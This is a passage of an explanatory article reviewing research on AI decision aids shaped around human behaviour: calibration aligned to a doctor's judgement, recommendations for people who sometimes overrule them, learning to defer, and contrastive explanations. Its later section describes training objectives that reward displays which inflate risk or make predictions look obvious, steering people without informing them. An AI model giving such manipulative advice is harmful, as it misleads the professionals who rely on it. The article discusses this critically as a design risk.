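| Chosen at random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Closest by the network trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The gains over random examples were 17.8 and 13.2 percentage points. On the insects, the standard network's "similar" cases were much worse than random ones, so displaying nearest cases without checking how they look to people is risky.

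No group worked without examples, so the study doesn't measure how much the examples helped. The standard classifiers were right more than 97% of the time on both tasks, so a hospital that only wanted accuracy would have done better to show these untrained workers the prediction. The results matter more for settings where people can improve on the classifier's predictions. Radiologists also might not judge similarity as the workers did.

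### Confidence that fits the doctor's own

A machine's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead a sensible doctor. Suppose she should treat patients whose risk is above 50%, and that these four groups are equally common:

| | Doctor thinks disease unlikely | Doctor thinks disease likely |
|---|---|---|
| Machine shows 0.4 | 10% have it | 70% have it |
| Machine shows 0.6 | 75% have it | 45% have it |

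The machine is calibrated, since 40% of the patients shown as 0.4 have the disease and 60% of those shown as 0.6 do. But among the patients the doctor suspects have the disease, she should treat those shown as 0.4 and not those shown as 0.6. This could happen if an old scar both raises the machine's number and looks like disease to her. She is unlikely to discover this rule, because anyone would take a higher number as a stronger reason to treat.

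Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that cases like this exist even when the person's confidence is a sensible guide to the outcome. They call the machine's confidence *aligned* with the person's if the outcome's true frequency never falls when one confidence rises and the other rises or stays the same. With perfect alignment, at least one optimal decision policy always treats higher confidence from either as a stronger reason to act.

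One way to do this is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the machine separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. She enters her own opinion first. If she suspects disease, the machine shows 0.70 for the first group in her column and 0.45 for the second. These numbers adapt to her and are also true, unlike the inflated risk that would correct the biased doctor's average.

There is still little evidence that training advice this way improves decisions. In existing data on four tasks, people with a machine's help outperformed the machine alone only at recognising cities, the task with the best alignment. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers urge caution.

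Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed that work with an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, in which 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65. They guessed once after seeing 21 of the cards and again after seeing a machine's confidence. When their first guess was poor, people in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. But the researchers created those groups by changing which cards people saw, and a hospital can't change what its doctors know in the same way. When the researchers kept the cards the same and realigned the machine's numbers, as a hospital could, the gain was about two percentage points. The realignment removed only about half of the largest misalignment, so a better one might achieve more.

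### Recommendations for people who will not always follow them

If people ignore some recommendations, the best recommendation can differ from the best prediction. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, describe a person by what she would do with no recommendation, A, and whether she would comply with one, C. Her decision is

D = the recommendation, if there is one and C = 1; otherwise A

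A recommendation affects the outcome only when the decision-maker follows it and would otherwise have done something else, so those are the cases where it should be right.

Suppose that among job applicants with a certain personality type, three are good engineers and two are bad salespeople. Most of these applicants are good, so a program that predicts as accurately as possible from personality type alone will recommend "hire". But if the manager knows that all engineers are good, she will hire them whatever the program recommends. The recommendation affects her decision only about the salespeople, so it should be "don't hire".

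McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online game with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions. Participants knew the role each applicant wanted, while the program had data only on personality type. All participants could see how role and personality together determined which applicants were good, and they could see the program's full list of recommendations.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
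|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best prediction, but none where people would do better alone | 78.8% |
| Best prediction for non-engineers | 81.6% |
| Both changes | 80.1% |

An ideal reasoner who knew only the role, or only the personality type, would be right 76% of the time. People who saw the non-engineer recommendations did better than that, so they achieved complementarity. They also went against the program more often than people who saw the best predictions (25.6% vs. 19.7% of the time), so a company that chose the program managers followed more often would have chosen the worse one.

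This is the clearest experimental support for designing advice around people's responses, because the researchers assigned the programs at random and changed little else. But the setting was favourable, because they had arranged for people to be certain about engineers and correctly guessed that people would overrule the program there. An ideal reasoner using the recommendations with both changes would have made one mistake in 25 decisions. Participants made about five, so they missed most of the possible gain.

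### Dividing the cases between person and machine

Another option is *learning to defer*, in which a program decides some cases and hands the rest to a person. Suppose that 60 out of 100 loan applications are routine, and the program is right on 90% of these and a loan officer on 80%. On the 40 unusual ones, the program is right 60% of the time and the officer 75%. Either alone gets 78 applications right. If the program takes the routine cases and the officer takes the unusual ones, together they get 84 right.

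To train such a system, developers need the officer's past decisions as well as the outcomes. The program learns to estimate whether it or the officer is more likely to be right about each case, and it can become less accurate on the cases it will hand over to become more accurate on the others. Developers may also add a small penalty for each case handed over, since it takes an expert's time. Hilgard and colleagues point out that deferral is a special case of their method, in which the person always accepts the machine's decision when it makes one.

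This approach would suit the radiologists who counted the same evidence twice, but researchers often test it on recorded answers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used recorded human labels for small photos and added errors so that each of three "experts" was good at only some categories. The program learned to send photos to suitable experts, but people's real strengths may be harder to detect than those researchers build in.

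A milder version leaves every decision with the person but gives advice only when it is likely to help. In an experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people responded more strongly to advice when it came less often. Their own first estimates also improved more under a policy that had learned when to advise. The experiment did not establish whether they improved more because the advice was rarer or because it was more informative.

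People can also choose when to let a machine act. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who could mute AI teammates that answered questions on their own and sometimes lost points. The researchers estimated that the teams captured 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have allowed, though 73% of the mutings came later than they should have. Unlike loan officers, quiz players find out within seconds whether an answer was right.

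### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

The methods so far adjust the advice but leave the person's own judgement unchanged. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) teach people using a model of the mistakes people make.

Participants chose the best of seven exercises for an imaginary person. The researchers fitted the same scoring formula twice, once to an expert's choices and once to ordinary people's choices. The two versions put different weights on intensity, goals and preferences. For each case, the version fitted to ordinary people's choices predicted which wrong answer people were likely to give. A program then compared the recommended exercise with that answer, feature by feature, using the expert's weights, and a language model described only the differences.

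One imaginary client, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates. In the *contrastive explanation*, the participant reads that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. Their performance on the last five, adjusted for their performance on the first five, measured what they had learned.

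| Help on the 14 middle questions | Later accuracy without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation and ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |

The difference between the last row and ordinary explanations was statistically significant. The advantage over a random alternative was only marginally significant, so some of the benefit may come from seeing any comparison. The researchers report no loss of accuracy while people had the AI's help.

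The comparison with people who had no help is less reliable because the researchers removed participants with very low accuracy only from the groups that had the AI, which would raise those groups' averages. This exclusion should matter less for comparisons among the AI groups. The researchers also tested people straight after practice, so the experiment can't show how long the learning lasts.

If the result holds for professionals, an explanation could help the biased doctor by pointing out that many doctors blame anxiety for breathlessness in patients under 40, and showing why this patient's blood test makes anxiety unlikely. Unlike a display adjusted to offset her error, this could also help her with patients she sees without the machine.

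### Collecting the decisions, and keeping them current

All of these methods need data about people, and some need a lot. At four minutes each, the 6,000 decisions in the loan experiment would take professional loan officers 400 hours. Online workers cost less, but a display trained on their decisions corrects their mistakes, and loan officers may make different ones. Because arbitrary displays make decisions worse, the early rounds would also have to use old applications. Few of those with known outcomes come from the kind of applicant the bank usually refuses.

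Designers can replace some of the data with assumptions. McLaughlin and Spiess show how to choose recommendations from records of unaided decisions, by assuming that people are more likely to comply where they decide badly. That is a strong assumption, since the bail judges often overruled their points table and most of them did so badly. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the need for data in systems that work with many experts.

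People also differ, but Hilgard and colleagues treat h as fixed, either for one person or for a stable crowd. In the simulated emergency room, a score without race and income is ideal for a doctor who adds the delay, but a colleague who ignores the delay would never see a total above 2 and would miss every high-risk patient. The researchers avoided this problem with the scatterplots by training them separately for each student. Someone who associated straight lines with the letter X could get a view in which the Xs looked like lines, but that view might not help anyone else.

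Even one person will change, partly in response to the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a recommendation to hire means less if the program recommends hiring everybody. Designers who change the rule for giving advice may therefore also change the behaviour they measured to choose the new rule. They could keep collecting decisions and retraining, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts who change over time, but handling such change is not yet a standard part of the theory. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behaviour and missing expert answers as outside its analysis.

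The stand-in ĥ also predicts less well each time φ changes, because people then see displays unlike the ones it learned from. In the loan experiment, Hilgard and colleagues reused decisions from the previous round and planned to stop an update once ĥ's uncertainty had doubled. Those precautions work during training, when new decisions are still being collected. Once a bank is using the system, a very unusual application could produce a display that nobody has responded to before. The bank could show a plain prediction in such cases, if it can recognise them.

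We can't tell from these experiments how serious the problems are in real workplaces. The people who tried the scatterplots, faces, hiring game and contrastive explanations were students or online workers, usually in a single session. A trial in a hospital or bank would have to run long enough for staff to get used to the advice, and then measure their decisions again.

### Advice that steers without informing

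Hilgard and colleagues' training objective rewards any display that leads to the right action, whether or not the display is true. For the doctor who underestimates risk in younger patients, training could produce a display that inflates the risk. The objective does not distinguish this from helping her understand the patient.

Liu and colleagues measured how effective steering can be. In one condition they showed the most similar example from the class that the model predicted and the least similar one from the other class, which made the prediction look obvious. Accuracy rose from 95.3% to 97.8% on the insects and from 79.1% to 90.0% on the X-rays. A hospital that chose its display by accuracy alone would have picked this one, but they advise against using it in practice because it would make the model's wrong answers look just as obvious.

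Hilgard and colleagues acknowledge the danger and compare their method to other persuasive technology, whose goals may differ from the user's. They add that a system designed to correct people's biases must first learn them, and that a record of each officer's biases could harm her if an employer misused it.

Designers can reduce the risk by restricting the training to displays of accurate information, as with the scatterplots, which were all real views of the data, and multicalibrated confidence, which is a real frequency. The hiring game is more reassuring, because participants could see the whole rule behind the advice and still did better when it was designed around their behaviour. Designers can also test people without the advice afterwards, as Buçinca and colleagues did. If people decide no better than before, the advice may have steered them without teaching them.

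### What an auditor can still check

A loan officer can't check a facial expression line by line, as she can a points table, and a bank could hardly cite the assistant's worried expression as its reason for refusing an applicant. An auditor would have to examine both the network that produces the faces and the one that imitates the officers, and then find out how real officers respond to the faces.

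Advice trained on people's decisions can be less opaque. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes TeamRules, a program that gives advice as readable if-then rules. It advises a person only when a rule covers the case and a model of her behaviour estimates at least a 50% chance that she will accept the advice. Training minimises the team's expected errors plus a penalty for each time the advice leads to a different decision from the one she would have made alone.

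Even if a rule trained this way is readable, an auditor can't judge it by itself. In the example of the engineers and salespeople, "don't hire" is wrong about most of the group, so an auditor who scored it as a prediction would reject it. It works only because managers overrule it for engineers. If the company later let the program decide alone, or hired managers who always followed the rule, it would turn away good engineers. The auditor therefore also needs the designers' assumptions about people, and recent decisions to check those assumptions against.
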